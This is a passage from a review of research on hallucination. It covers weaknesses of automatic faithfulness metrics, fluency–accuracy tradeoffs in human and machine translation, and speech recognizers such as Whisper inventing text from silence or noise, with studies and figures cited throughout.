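Agreement rates also depend on what the labels are supposed to measure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) studied faithfulness-style automatic labels used to judge factual correctness. Removing extra detail from the answers cut the false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%. Many of those alarms would have been correct if the target had been faithfulness. Even the improved judge that Tamber and colleagues tested treated such details inconsistently, flagging 34 of 84 summaries whose additions human annotators had considered harmless because they were true.

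### Copying and length

A summarizer can raise its score on many of these metrics by copying sentences from the source. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added random source sentences to summaries with known errors, leaving the errors in place. This inflated the scores on four of the six metrics they tested, often by as much as correcting the errors by hand raised them. The exceptions were QuestEval, which barely responded to the corrections either, and a GPT-4o-mini judge.

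In the SummaC example, a copied sentence has almost perfect support, so adding one raises the average from 0.67 to about 0.75, and adding five raises it to about 0.88, even though the unsupported third sentence is still there. Copied text is faithful, but a system that copies more summarizes less, and its score is a poor measure of how faithful it is when it writes its own sentences.

Ramprasad and Wallace also added empty phrases such as "the document discusses". This typically raised scores on the four vulnerable metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as real corrections did. In an extreme example they chose, the fragment "The document discusses" raised MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49. Empty phrases affected the GPT-4o-mini judge's scores much less.

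A longer summary makes more claims and so has more chances to get something wrong. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that faithfulness scores fell as responses got longer, so it averaged faithfulness with completeness to avoid rewarding very short answers. But in any metric that averages over sentences or facts, a single error lowers the score less in a longer text.

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of length on translation scores. They took professional translations that they treated as free of errors and scored the first segment of each document (a sentence or two), then the first two together, and so on up to five. The scores should have stayed the same, since the added segments were also treated as correct, but all six metrics gave lower scores to the longer passages in all ten language pairs. On a 100-point scale, where a minor MQM error is worth four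 points, COMET-KIWI's scores fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points and those of a judge based on Qwen3-8B fell by 5.4 to 13.5.

The researchers traced the problem in one of the metrics, Google's MetricX, to its training data, which contained few long error-free translations. Training MetricX to predict errors per unit of length reduced the problem.

A second experiment compared longer and shorter translations of the same passage when two professional annotators had rated them equal. COMET-KIWI gave the shorter version the better score in 60% of comparisons for translations into English, but only 50% for translations out of English. A judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the shorter version only about 41% of the time. A training method that makes outputs longer could therefore look better or worse depending on the metric.

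### Subtle errors and fluent text

Metrics also miss small errors and penalize harmless changes. Wang and colleagues gave AlignScore a passage about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise. A claim that called her "Mari Louze" scored 0.97, almost as high as one with the correct name. In another example, changing "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft" lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.02.

These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. In a broader test, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict human labels of faithfulness from surface features such as word overlap. All six metrics did worse on the summaries that this classifier got wrong, so the metrics are least reliable when an unfaithful summary reuses the source's words or a faithful one rephrases them heavily.

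Another weakness of language models as judges is that their own knowledge occasionally leads them to favor claims that are true but unfaithful to the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini encyclopedia articles altered to contain false claims, along with one summary that matched the altered article and one that was true but contradicted it. The judge scored the true but unfaithful summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the unsupported summary in the equivalent test with unaltered articles.

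If metrics were also lenient towards fluent text, they would hide the loss of faithfulness they are supposed to detect. The evidence that they are is thin and mixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia, who found that reference-free translation metrics relied heavily on fluency rather than fidelity to the source. But when Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran their own tests, inserting a fluency error changed scores less than inserting an accuracy error. *Multi-Dimensional Machine Translation Evaluation* (2024) found that COMET and COMET-KIWI scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with human ratings of fluency in Korean.

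### Do translation metrics favor accuracy?

Shayegh and colleagues tested this directly. They took the pairs of WMT systems in which one system was more accurate and the other more fluent, and checked which one each metric ranked higher. Averaged over five datasets, these were the results:

| Method of ranking | More accurate system ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Total MQM penalty, from human annotators | 86% |
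| COMET-KIWI (largest version) | 78% |
| BLEU and chrF, which count overlaps with a reference | 71% |
| COMET | 67% |
| MetricX-24 | 64% |
| Gemma 3, which sees only the translation | 38% |

They found a similar pattern for single sentences. When two translations had the same fluency penalty but differed by one point in accuracy, their MetricX-24 scores differed by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.26 for a one-point difference in fluency.

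The standard way of ranking metrics also favors metrics that lean towards accuracy. WMT scores metrics by how well their rankings of translation systems match the human ranking, which is based on total MQM penalties. The total is roughly the accuracy penalty plus the fluency penalty, so whichever varies more between systems has more influence on the order. If all the systems were equally fluent, accuracy alone would decide the order. In the five datasets, the variance of accuracy penalties was on average three times that of fluency penalties. The total ordered 96% of pairs of systems the same way as accuracy alone, and 76% the same way as fluency alone.

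Shayegh and colleagues identify two causes. One is that MQM and its annotators may punish accuracy errors more heavily, which they accept as expert judgment. The other is the choice of systems, which may happen to differ more in accuracy than in fluency. To separate the two, they used a ratio from the analysis of variance:

$$F = \frac{\text{variation between systems}}{\text{variation within systems}}$$

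If annotators doubled every accuracy penalty, *F* would stay the same because its numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor. A difference in *F* therefore points to the choice of systems. The average was 38.5 for accuracy and 7.7 for fluency.

One remedy is to build artificial systems from the existing translations. If 15 systems have translated the same text, the first artificial system consists of the most accurate translation of each sentence, the second of the next most accurate, and so on. Sorting by fluency gives another 15. Using all 30 in place of the originals brings the two values of *F* much closer together, to 93.6 and 72.4.

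This changed how the 13 metrics ranked by the share of system pairs they ordered correctly. The largest COMET-KIWI fell from first to seventh, while a version of MetricX that the researchers had trained themselves rose from seventh to third. However, the new leader was a metric they had trained only on accuracy errors. Even in the balanced set, the human total still agreed with accuracy in 74% of conflicting pairs, so removing the effect of system choice did not give the two qualities equal weight.

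Shayegh himself argued in a follow-up with Kazemi that the artificial systems are also flawed. Real systems translate some sentences well and others badly, whereas a system made up entirely of second-best translations is unnaturally consistent. Shayegh and Kazemi instead keep the real systems and weight them unequally. Because nobody knows what a representative set of systems would look like, they also stop trying to remove bias and let users choose the balance. Changing the balance reordered several leading metrics for Chinese to English in 2023 but hardly affected them for English to German in 2024.

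Shayegh and colleagues take no position on whether the metrics' lean towards accuracy is a problem. It is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about fluent fabrication, since developers who optimize for these metrics are mostly rewarding accuracy. But ranking whole systems is much easier than spotting an invented clause. Without seeing the source, Gemma 3 correctly ranked 81% of the pairs in which one system was both more accurate and more fluent than the other. A metric can therefore rank systems well by accuracy even if it rarely detects fabrication.

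### Interpreting a change in score

Suppose a detector catches 81% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 13% of faithful ones, roughly the rates of the best judge that Tamber and colleagues tested on FaithBench. If 10% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, the detector will flag about 20% of them all. If training cuts the true rate to 5%, the detector will flag about 16%, so halving the true rate looks like a modest improvement.

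The same drop could occur with no reduction in fabrication. If training changed only the style of the summaries, so that the detector wrongly flagged 9% of faithful ones instead of 13%, the share it flagged would also fall to about 16%. Copying more from the source or changing the summaries' length could have this effect. Even a large test set would not reveal the mistake, because a larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that changes with style.

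Even a large gain in a faithfulness score may not mean that the output is more faithful. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding a fixed phrase often raised scores by more than switching from small models such as Llama-7B to GPT-4 or Gemini did.

Decoding can have an even larger effect. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, measured AlignScore for the same models under different decoding rules. On BBC articles, a small Llama model averaged 86 out of 100 with beam search, which keeps several promising partial outputs at each step, and 67 with random sampling. BART, an older summarizer, averaged 62 and 19. Comparing a model before and after training is therefore informative only if both versions use the same decoding rule.

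A higher score is stronger evidence of greater faithfulness if the outputs are about as long as before and copy about as much, and if scores on a different kind of metric also rise. Gains on both SummaC-Conv and AlignScore add little to a gain on one, because both metrics give copied sentences high scores and a model could improve on both just by copying more. Human checks help most when annotators judge each sentence separately, without knowing which model wrote it. A gain on the metric used as the training target is the weakest evidence, because the model may have learned to exploit that metric's flaws.

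## Fluency and accuracy in human and machine translations

The proof of a tradeoff applies to the best possible systems, so it cannot show whether the more fluent of two real translations is probably the less accurate. Researchers can test this on large collections of translations, but the answer depends on which translations they compare.

Researchers who study translation ratings have long held that accuracy and fluency rise together so closely that human raters struggle to tell them apart. Others expect them to conflict, because capturing every detail of a source tends to make a translation stiff. Lim and colleagues argue that both camps are right and that their disagreement is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

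### One sentence or a whole collection

Suppose three people each translate an easy sentence, such as a train time, and a hard one, such as a pun. These are invented ratings out of 10:

| | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, translator A | 8 | 10 |
| Easy sentence, translator B | 9 | 9 |
| Easy sentence, translator C | 10 | 8 |
| Hard sentence, translator A | 3 | 5 |
| Hard sentence, translator B | 4 | 4 |
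| Hard sentence, translator C | 5 | 3 |

Among the translations of either sentence, fluency falls by one point for each point that accuracy rises, a correlation of −1. Across all six translations the correlation is +0.81, because translations of the train time score well on both measures and translations of the pun score badly on both.

Translators always have a particular sentence to translate, so Lim and colleagues consider comparing translations of the same sentence the right way to understand their choices. This comparison is also more relevant to preference training, which compares alternative outputs for the same source.

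One real example is "I issued you a refund of the book", which eight entries in the WMT competitions translated into German. Accuracy and fluency ratings come from expert error annotations and run up to 25. "Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches" scored 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency, since "gab" ("gave") is less exact than "issued". "Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus" scored 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency. It has the exact verb, but in a tense that Germans typically use only in formal writing.

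Across the eight translations, the correlation between the fluency and accuracy ratings is −0.76. A strong negative correlation means that one score consistently falls as the other rises, but the drop can be tiny. For example, "Ich habe Ihnen das Buch zurückerstattet" received full marks for fluency and still scored 24.2 for accuracy.

Lim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in three collections, keeping only source segments (mostly single sentences) with at least four different translations:

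| Collection | Source segments | Translations per segment | Pooled correlation, model's estimates | Pooled correlation, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators in 15 research studies | 399 | 10.9 | 0.63 | no ratings |
| Russian trainee translators | 1,079 | 10.5 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| Machine translations from WMT, 2020 to 2023 | 11,219 | 9.9 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

Lim and colleagues used NLLB-200, an open translation model, to estimate fluency and accuracy. For fluency, they used log *p(y)*, the log-probability of the translation *y* on its own. For accuracy, they used log *p(x | y)*, the log-probability of the source *x* given the translation, which is low if the translation has lost information. By these measures, most segments in all three collections showed a tradeoff, even though the pooled correlations were clearly positive.

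Part of this result is arithmetic. Bayes' rule implies that

$$\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

For a given source, log *p(x)* is constant. If the translations being compared are all good, with similar values of *p(y | x)*, the two terms on the left have a nearly constant sum, so a gain in one requires a loss in the other. Lim and colleagues expect a tradeoff for this reason. It also means that comparing only good translations helps create the tradeoff, much as it did for the leading WMT24 systems that Flamich and colleagues plotted. Selection may not fully explain the tradeoff, since in simulations that used random numbers in place of sentences, a weaker one usually remained when all candidates were included.

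Length also distorts these estimates. Every extra word lowers a text's probability, so long sources score low on both measures and short sources score high. This alone would produce a positive correlation when different sources are pooled. Among translations of the same source, omitting something raises log *p(y)*. Twelve WMT entries translated a two-sentence passage about Ashanti Development, a group that works with communities in Ghana, and three of them left out the second sentence. Those three had the highest fluency by the model's estimate. Human annotators also gave them nearly full marks for fluency, and rated their accuracy 19, 23 and 23 out of 25 despite the missing sentence.

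The human ratings show the same pattern as the model's estimates, but more weakly. Fluency and accuracy were negatively correlated in most rated segments. In the WMT data, however, the reported test statistic implies that the average correlation differed from the result for randomly shuffled ratings by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with more than half a standard deviation for the model's estimates. The trainees' pooled ratings were not positively correlated, so the full paradox appears in only one of the two rated collections. Lim and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, since well over half of the trainees' translations had perfect scores on each measure.

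The strength of a segment's tradeoff by the model's estimates was also almost uncorrelated with its strength by human ratings (the correlations were 0.003 and 0.022). Some of the tradeoff in the human ratings may come from the rating scheme, because annotators put each error in a single category. An odd word lowers the accuracy score if the annotator labels it a mistranslation and the fluency score if she labels it awkward style, so two translations with much the same fault can appear to show a tradeoff.

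### Novels

Literary translators have more freedom to rephrase than news translators. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, analyzed 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations came from human translators, Google Translate, and a small version of TranslateGemma, an open language model built for translation.

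To score fluency, they replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "Ivan asked Dmitry" became "proper noun, past-tense verb, proper noun". They then trained a simple classifier to tell translated paragraphs from paragraphs in 115 novels originally written in English. On books left out of its training, the classifier was right 76% of the time. A paragraph's fluency score was one minus the classifier's probability that it was a translation, which is closer to a measure of naturalness than of fluency. They measured faithfulness with COMET-KIWI, which scores a translation without a reference.

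The raw rank correlation between the two scores was −0.037. It was −0.086 for paragraphs under 100 words and −0.015 for longer ones.

Length was hiding part of the relationship. Longer paragraphs scored lower on both faithfulness (a correlation of −0.264) and fluency (−0.157), which makes the two scores rise and fall together. The standard formula for a partial correlation removes this effect. With *F* for fluency, *K* for the COMET-KIWI score and *L* for length,

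$$\rho_{FK \cdot L} = \frac{\rho_{FK} - \rho_{FL}\,\rho_{KL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{FL}^2)(1-\rho_{KL}^2)}} = \frac{-0.037 - (-0.157)(-0.264)}{\sqrt{(1-0.157^2)(1-0.264^2)}} \approx -0.083$$

| Translations | Correlation after controlling for length |
|---|---|
| All | −0.083 |
| Human | −0.078 |
| Google Translate | −0.051 |
| TranslateGemma | +0.013 |

The figure for all translations is more negative than any of the three below it. Human translations resembled original English more often than machine translations did, and more of them had low COMET-KIWI scores, so the pooled figure reflects this difference between the groups as well as any relationship within each group.

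These effects are very small. A correlation of −0.083 means fluency accounts for about 0.7% of the variation in faithfulness ranks. The strongest correlation for any range of lengths, −0.125 for paragraphs of 61 to 100 words, corresponds to 1.6%. When Griebel and Underwood changed the classifier's features or its training sample, the overall correlation weakened to between −0.034 and −0.072.

It is also unclear whether the lower scores reflect lost meaning. Griebel and Underwood note that COMET-KIWI may give higher scores to translations that keep the structure of the source, which would put free but faithful translations at a disadvantage. A similar bias could explain a result in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which describes a language model that judges translations without a reference. Machine translations that people had corrected had an average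 rank of 1.3 among the competing systems, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The model's developers could not tell whether it was marking down freer wording or whether the corrected translations were more polished.

The fluency score favors paragraphs whose grammar resembles that of older fiction, because the English novels used for comparison date from 1800 to 1930. A system that writes good modern English may therefore lose points.

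TranslateGemma's result is weak evidence that language models avoid the tradeoff. It comes from one small model, and the machine translations' COMET-KIWI scores were bunched near the top, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The human result matters more for explaining the pattern, because people showed it more strongly than either machine despite never having undergone preference training.

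Griebel and Underwood also compared different paragraphs with one another, so their study does not test the tradeoff among alternative translations of the same text.

### Fluent output unrelated to the source

Fluency and accuracy can be only weakly related on average even when some translations fail completely. Such failures became a well-known problem in the late 2010s, when neural networks were replacing statistical systems that assembled translations from stored phrases.

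Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a statistical system and a neural system on German and English medical texts and tested both on software manuals, laws, film subtitles and the Koran. The neural system translated a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it" as "pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

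One of the researchers rated a sample of translations without knowing which system had produced them. On the unfamiliar texts, 35% of the neural translations were at least partly fluent but failed to convey the source, compared with 4% of the statistical ones. On medical texts the figures were 2% and 1%. The rater put 2% of the human reference translations in the same category, which roughly indicates the error rate. BLEU scores, which count overlaps with a reference translation, barely differed between the systems on unfamiliar text, averaging 11.7 and 11.8.

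Müller and colleagues trace the failures to how neural systems work. A statistical system has an explicit mechanism for covering every part of the source. A neural system is a language model of the target language that also receives a numerical representation of the source, and nothing forces it to use all of that representation. If the source is unlike anything in the training data, the model can in effect stop using it and produce the kind of sentence it was trained on.

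Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, identified a further cause: during standard training, a model always sees the correct previous words, so it learns to rely on them heavily. In use, it sees its own previous words, which may be wrong. They compared the probabilities that a medical translation system gave to correct translations of unfamiliar text and to random medical sentences. After the first few words, the probabilities were about the same, so once the system had started on the wrong sentence, the source would do little to correct it.

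They then trained the system further by having it generate several whole translations and favoring those with more overlap with a reference. This cut the share of detached translations on unfamiliar text from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another, with essentially no loss on medical text. Some of the improved output was less fluent. For a line from the Koran that warns against listening to those who deny the truth, the original system wrote "Do not drive or use machines". After the extra training, it wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", which contains a garbled form of the German word for "deniers". The researchers preferred the second translation because it was at least an attempt to convey the source.

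### How often current models do it

Language models have seen far more kinds of text than a system trained only on medical documents. For widely used languages, complete failures are now rare. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a language model tuned for translation, to translate about half a million English news sentences into each of five languages. An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations and 0.46% of the Chinese ones. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 87% of the flagged German translations they checked and 97% of the Chinese ones.

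For *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues collected about 16 million translations from four commercial models and confirmed 5,435 failures, roughly one in 3,000. Many were in the wrong language, which a reader would notice at once. Others were fluent but included invented details. One Chinese translation of a sentence about buying a TV box added that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

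Wu and colleagues also report failure rates of 33% to 84% for 17 models, but they chose the test sentences because a model had already failed on them. The one-in-3,000 figure is closer to an everyday rate, though it is probably too low, because linguists saw only translations that at least two of three language models had flagged, and the definition excluded minor additions.

Unfamiliar text now often means text in languages with little material online. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found rates well above 10% for some translation directions, mainly those involving such languages. The problem persisted in newer models. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on sentences about COVID-19. Four people compared English translations from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google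 model, with human-written references. These are the shares they put in the worst category, which covers critical errors and incomprehensible output as well as invention:

| Source language | Worst category |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0% to 2.4%, depending on the rater |
| Eritrean Tigrinya | 6.6% |
| Lingala | 7.1% |
| Dinka | 38% to 60%, depending on the rater |

The Hindi and Dinka samples had only 42 sentences each, but the gap between them is too large to be an accident of sampling.

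The failures in Dinka and similar languages resemble those of the medical system. GPT-5.4 translated a clause about time limits on surveillance from Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad, as a statement that people have ten fingers and ten toes. Gemini turned a sentence about compulsory face masks in Panama into one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion, apparently because it had recognized one word. It also translated a neutral sentence in Nigerian Fulfulde about ways to measure mortality as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll." An English reader would have no reason to suspect that this translation was wrong, and it could do harm in a pandemic.

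Small additions are harder to count. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe their experience at a commercial translation company. One English sentence contained a warning about the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributed the program to North Korea. The company's quality model rated some translations with additions as good when human translators had graded them lower.

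Some additions are useful, such as spelling out an acronym for readers who don't know it, which a human translator might also do. Vasileva and Sim found that such cases complicated detection. In their set of 197 translations, 22 contained additions, but the set was built to study the problem, so it doesn't show how often additions occur in everyday use. The studies that do give rates for widely used languages mostly count gross failures, such as changing the subject entirely. A system could make smaller additions, such as a country's name, far more often.

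### From correlation to optimization

Suppose a developer keeps only the most fluent of several drafts. With ten drafts and scores that follow a bell curve, the chosen draft is on average about 1.54 standard deviations more fluent than a typical draft. If the correlation between fluency and accuracy were −0.08, its expected accuracy would be lower by 0.08 × 1.54, or about 0.12 standard deviations, which few readers would notice. Among the eight real translations of the refund sentence, the five with full marks for fluency averaged 23.4 for accuracy, compared with 23.9 for all eight.

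This calculation assumes that only the choice among drafts changes, but training changes the drafts themselves. A system that learns more idioms can improve in both fluency and accuracy. A system under strong optimization pressure can move to outputs unlike any in the collection, where the old correlation no longer applies. For example, no one could have predicted from correlations among medical translations that a system would produce sentences about kidney patients when given film subtitles to translate.

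The correlations may also have causes other than fluency. Translators of novels who write more natural English may be the ones who take more liberties with the text. In that case, asking one of them to write more smoothly might not affect her accuracy.

Experiments that change one thing at a time avoid these problems, and Wang and Sennrich's paper includes one that tests optimization directly. They had the medical system search more thoroughly for high-probability translations by keeping 50 partial translations at each step instead of one. On unfamiliar text, the share of fluent but detached translations rose from 27% to 39%. The system's probabilities depended on both fluency and the source, but on such text they depended so little on the source that a more thorough search often found a likely-sounding sentence about something else.

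## Speech transcripts that contain words nobody said

Speech recognizers can fail like the medical translation system that produced text about kidney patients when given film subtitles. Most modern recognizers produce text with a decoder that works much like a language model. If a recording contains little intelligible speech, the decoder may output a fluent sentence that nobody spoke.

### Sound and expectation

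Older recognizers had two separate parts. An acoustic model estimated how well a sequence of words *y* matched the audio *a*, and a language model estimated how likely the words were in the first place. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(y \mid a) \propto P(a \mid y)\, P(y)$$

Suppose a nurse says "take no more than ten", and people who start that sentence end it with "two" 12 times as often as with "ten" (an invented figure). In a clear recording, the sound might fit "ten" 1,000 times better than "two", so the odds favor "ten" by about 83 to 1. If a cough covers the word and the sound fits "ten" only three times better, the odds favor "two" by 4 to 1. With no usable sound, they favor "two" by 12 to 1.

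Newer recognizers do both jobs in one network. An encoder turns the recording into lists of numbers, and a decoder predicts each next token from those numbers and the tokens so far. The sound's contribution is no longer a separate term, but researchers can estimate it by removing some of the sound.

Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, did this with six recognizers. They replaced the audio of a word with silence, giving an edited recording $\tilde{a}$, and measured how much less probable the correct tokens became:

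$$\Delta_t = \log \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, a)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{a})}$$

Depending on the recognizer, 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed single words kept at least half of their probability after their audio was removed. The recognizers usually still produced these words when they transcribed the edited recordings from scratch.

Neighboring sounds can carry traces of a word, so the recognizers did not necessarily guess a third of the words. Sailor and colleagues caution that weak dependence on a word's own audio does not prove that the word came from linguistic context alone. Filling in words is useful, and people do it constantly in noisy rooms. It becomes a problem when the speaker says something unexpected or says nothing.

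### Invented sentences in interviews

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the problem. It tested Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, on 13,140 short recordings from interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers ran each recording through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, then compared the transcripts, because they had noticed that invented text usually changed between runs while correct text stayed the same. One person said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began with a slightly garbled version of this, but one continued with softened butter in a mixing bowl and the other with sticks dipped in egg wash.

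Manual review confirmed invented text in the transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, since this method misses invented text that was identical in both runs.

Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, Koenecke and colleagues classified 38% as potentially harmful. About half of those contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, the transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings. Others contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, or misrepresented who was speaking, for example by thanking viewers.

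Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of people without it. Pauses are a likely reason, since on average 41% of a recording of a person with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the rest. Recordings with more non-speech were also more likely to contain invented text in a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics. But pauses can't be the whole explanation, because among speakers with aphasia, the average share of non-speech was similar in recordings with invented text (42.4%) and without it (40.6%).

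OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023. When the researchers retested the 187 recordings in December, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of them. Chance cannot explain so large a drop, because it had invented text in 83% of the original runs on these recordings.

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable fabrications when they ran the same 187 recordings through services from five competing companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison was biased against Whisper because it used only recordings on which Whisper had already failed.

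### Text from silence and noise

A simpler test is to use audio with no speech, so that any text is invented. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper 301,317 such clips, including animals, machines, static and silence. Whisper produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them.

"Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of the inventions. Others credited subtitles to Amara, a subtitling community, which suggests that the phrases came from the training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with whatever text came with it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody checked these pairs by hand, so music or silence could come with arbitrary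 text. Training on such pairs teaches a model to produce words when nobody is speaking.

Whisper learned to predict transcripts without being trained to choose between a smoother transcript and a more faithful one. Like the summarizers that imitated BBC introductions, it shows that models can fabricate fluent text without preference training.

Noise can also spoil the transcript of a recording that contains clear speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. When the added sound lasted 10 seconds, 12% of the transcripts contained stock phrases or got stuck repeating themselves, and when it lasted 30 seconds, 45% did. Searching more thoroughly, by keeping five partial transcripts at each step instead of one, raised the overall rate of these errors from about 20% to 28%. Wang and Sennrich had also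 found that a more thorough search in translation produced more text unrelated to the source.

Published rates of invented text vary partly because researchers count differently. For the same 8,732 clips of city noise, Aparin and colleagues report that the large-v3 version of Whisper invented text for about 95%, while Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, report 76%. Whisper estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and its software can discard the transcript on that basis. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded a transcript whenever this probability exceeded 0.6. Aparin and colleagues also required low confidence in the words, so they kept many invented transcripts to which Whisper had assigned high probabilities.

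The type of recording makes an even bigger difference. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, searched several collections for loops and for words where a voice detector found no speech. These failures affected 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but only 0.41% from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube and podcasts but cuts its clips to the speech. The rate for speeches in parliament was 0.05%. Tests on neatly cut speech are therefore a poor guide to how often these failures occur when a recorder is left running in a meeting room.

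### Newer recognizers

OpenAI's Whisper is not the only speech recognizer that invents text. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia recognizers on recordings of companies' earnings calls. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips and marked any transcribed words with no phonetic basis in the audio. Each of the seven recognizers invented text for between 21% and 44% of the clips. The researchers chose clips on which the recognizers disagreed, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

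Many of the inventions were fillers such as "okay" and "thank you". But a language model rated more than a quarter of all the inventions as severe distortions of meaning, even for speech recognizers whose inventions were mostly minor.

Some recent recognizers connect an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model. They rarely invent words on ordinary speech, though the language model might be expected to make them favor plausible wording more strongly. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates of 0.014% in English for four such systems, or about one clip in 7,000, and 0.3% to 0.4% for speech that mixes languages.

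Similar systems do much worse on noise. For *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 difficult clips with no intelligible speech, and four recognizers produced text for 25% to 36% of them. One of the four was Qwen3-ASR, a version of which was among the systems with the 0.014% rate.

Speech recognizers built on general-purpose language models also fail in new ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which recognizers translated part of a sentence that mixed Chinese and English, or obeyed a spoken "please translate" instead of transcribing it. A translation may preserve the meaning, but the transcript then contains words the speaker didn't say.

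### What word error rate hides

Developers usually judge recognizers by word error rate (WER), which compares the output with a human transcript, the reference:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. Suppose a pharmacist says these ten words, "um you should uh not take um more than two".

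| Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| you should not take more than two | 3 deletions | 30% |
| um you should uh take um more than two | 1 deletion | 10% |
| um you should uh not take um more than ten | 1 substitution | 10% |

By this measure, the harmless transcript is three times as bad as the two that could lead to an overdose. Scoring software often removes fillers from the transcript and the reference before comparing them, which gives the harmless transcript a perfect score. Dropping "not" then counts as one error in seven words, the same as dropping "you".

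Rare but severe errors also barely change WER, because it is an average. The recordings in the aphasia study had about 14 words each. If 1.4% of them gained ten invented words each, the overall WER would rise by only one percentage point. The six recognizers that Sailor and colleagues tested had average WERs between 5.2% and 9.8%, so a recognizer could invent sentences at that rate and still rank well. Barański and colleagues found invented text in earnings-call transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%.

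A low WER also doesn't mean that a recognizer relies on the sound. Across the six recognizers and three speech collections, Sailor and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.03) between WER and the share of correct words that depended little on their own audio. The recognizer with the lowest average WER had the second-highest share of such words.

A word repeated a hundred times is harmless because any reader would notice it, but it raises the word error rate (WER) far more than a missing "not", which readers wouldn't notice. Zolkepli found that one version of Whisper tuned for Malay got stuck in a loop on about 1% of clips, and that those clips accounted for 27 of the 61 percentage points of WER on a set of Malaysian speech.

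For a recording without speech, *N* is zero and WER is undefined. A test set that contains only speech therefore can't show how often a recognizer fills silence with words.

### Suppressing invented text

Developers can screen the audio, filter the transcript or change the model. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared several methods on Whisper large-v3. The middle column averages their results on three sets of non-speech clips, and the other columns come from clear recordings of audiobooks:

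| Method | WER on clear speech | Non-speech clips given text | Real speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 4.1% | 47.2% | 0.04% |
| Separate voice detector | 2.7% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Decoder adjustment when silence is suspected | 6.2% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Decoder adjustment at all times | 13.0% | 0.9% | 10.5% |

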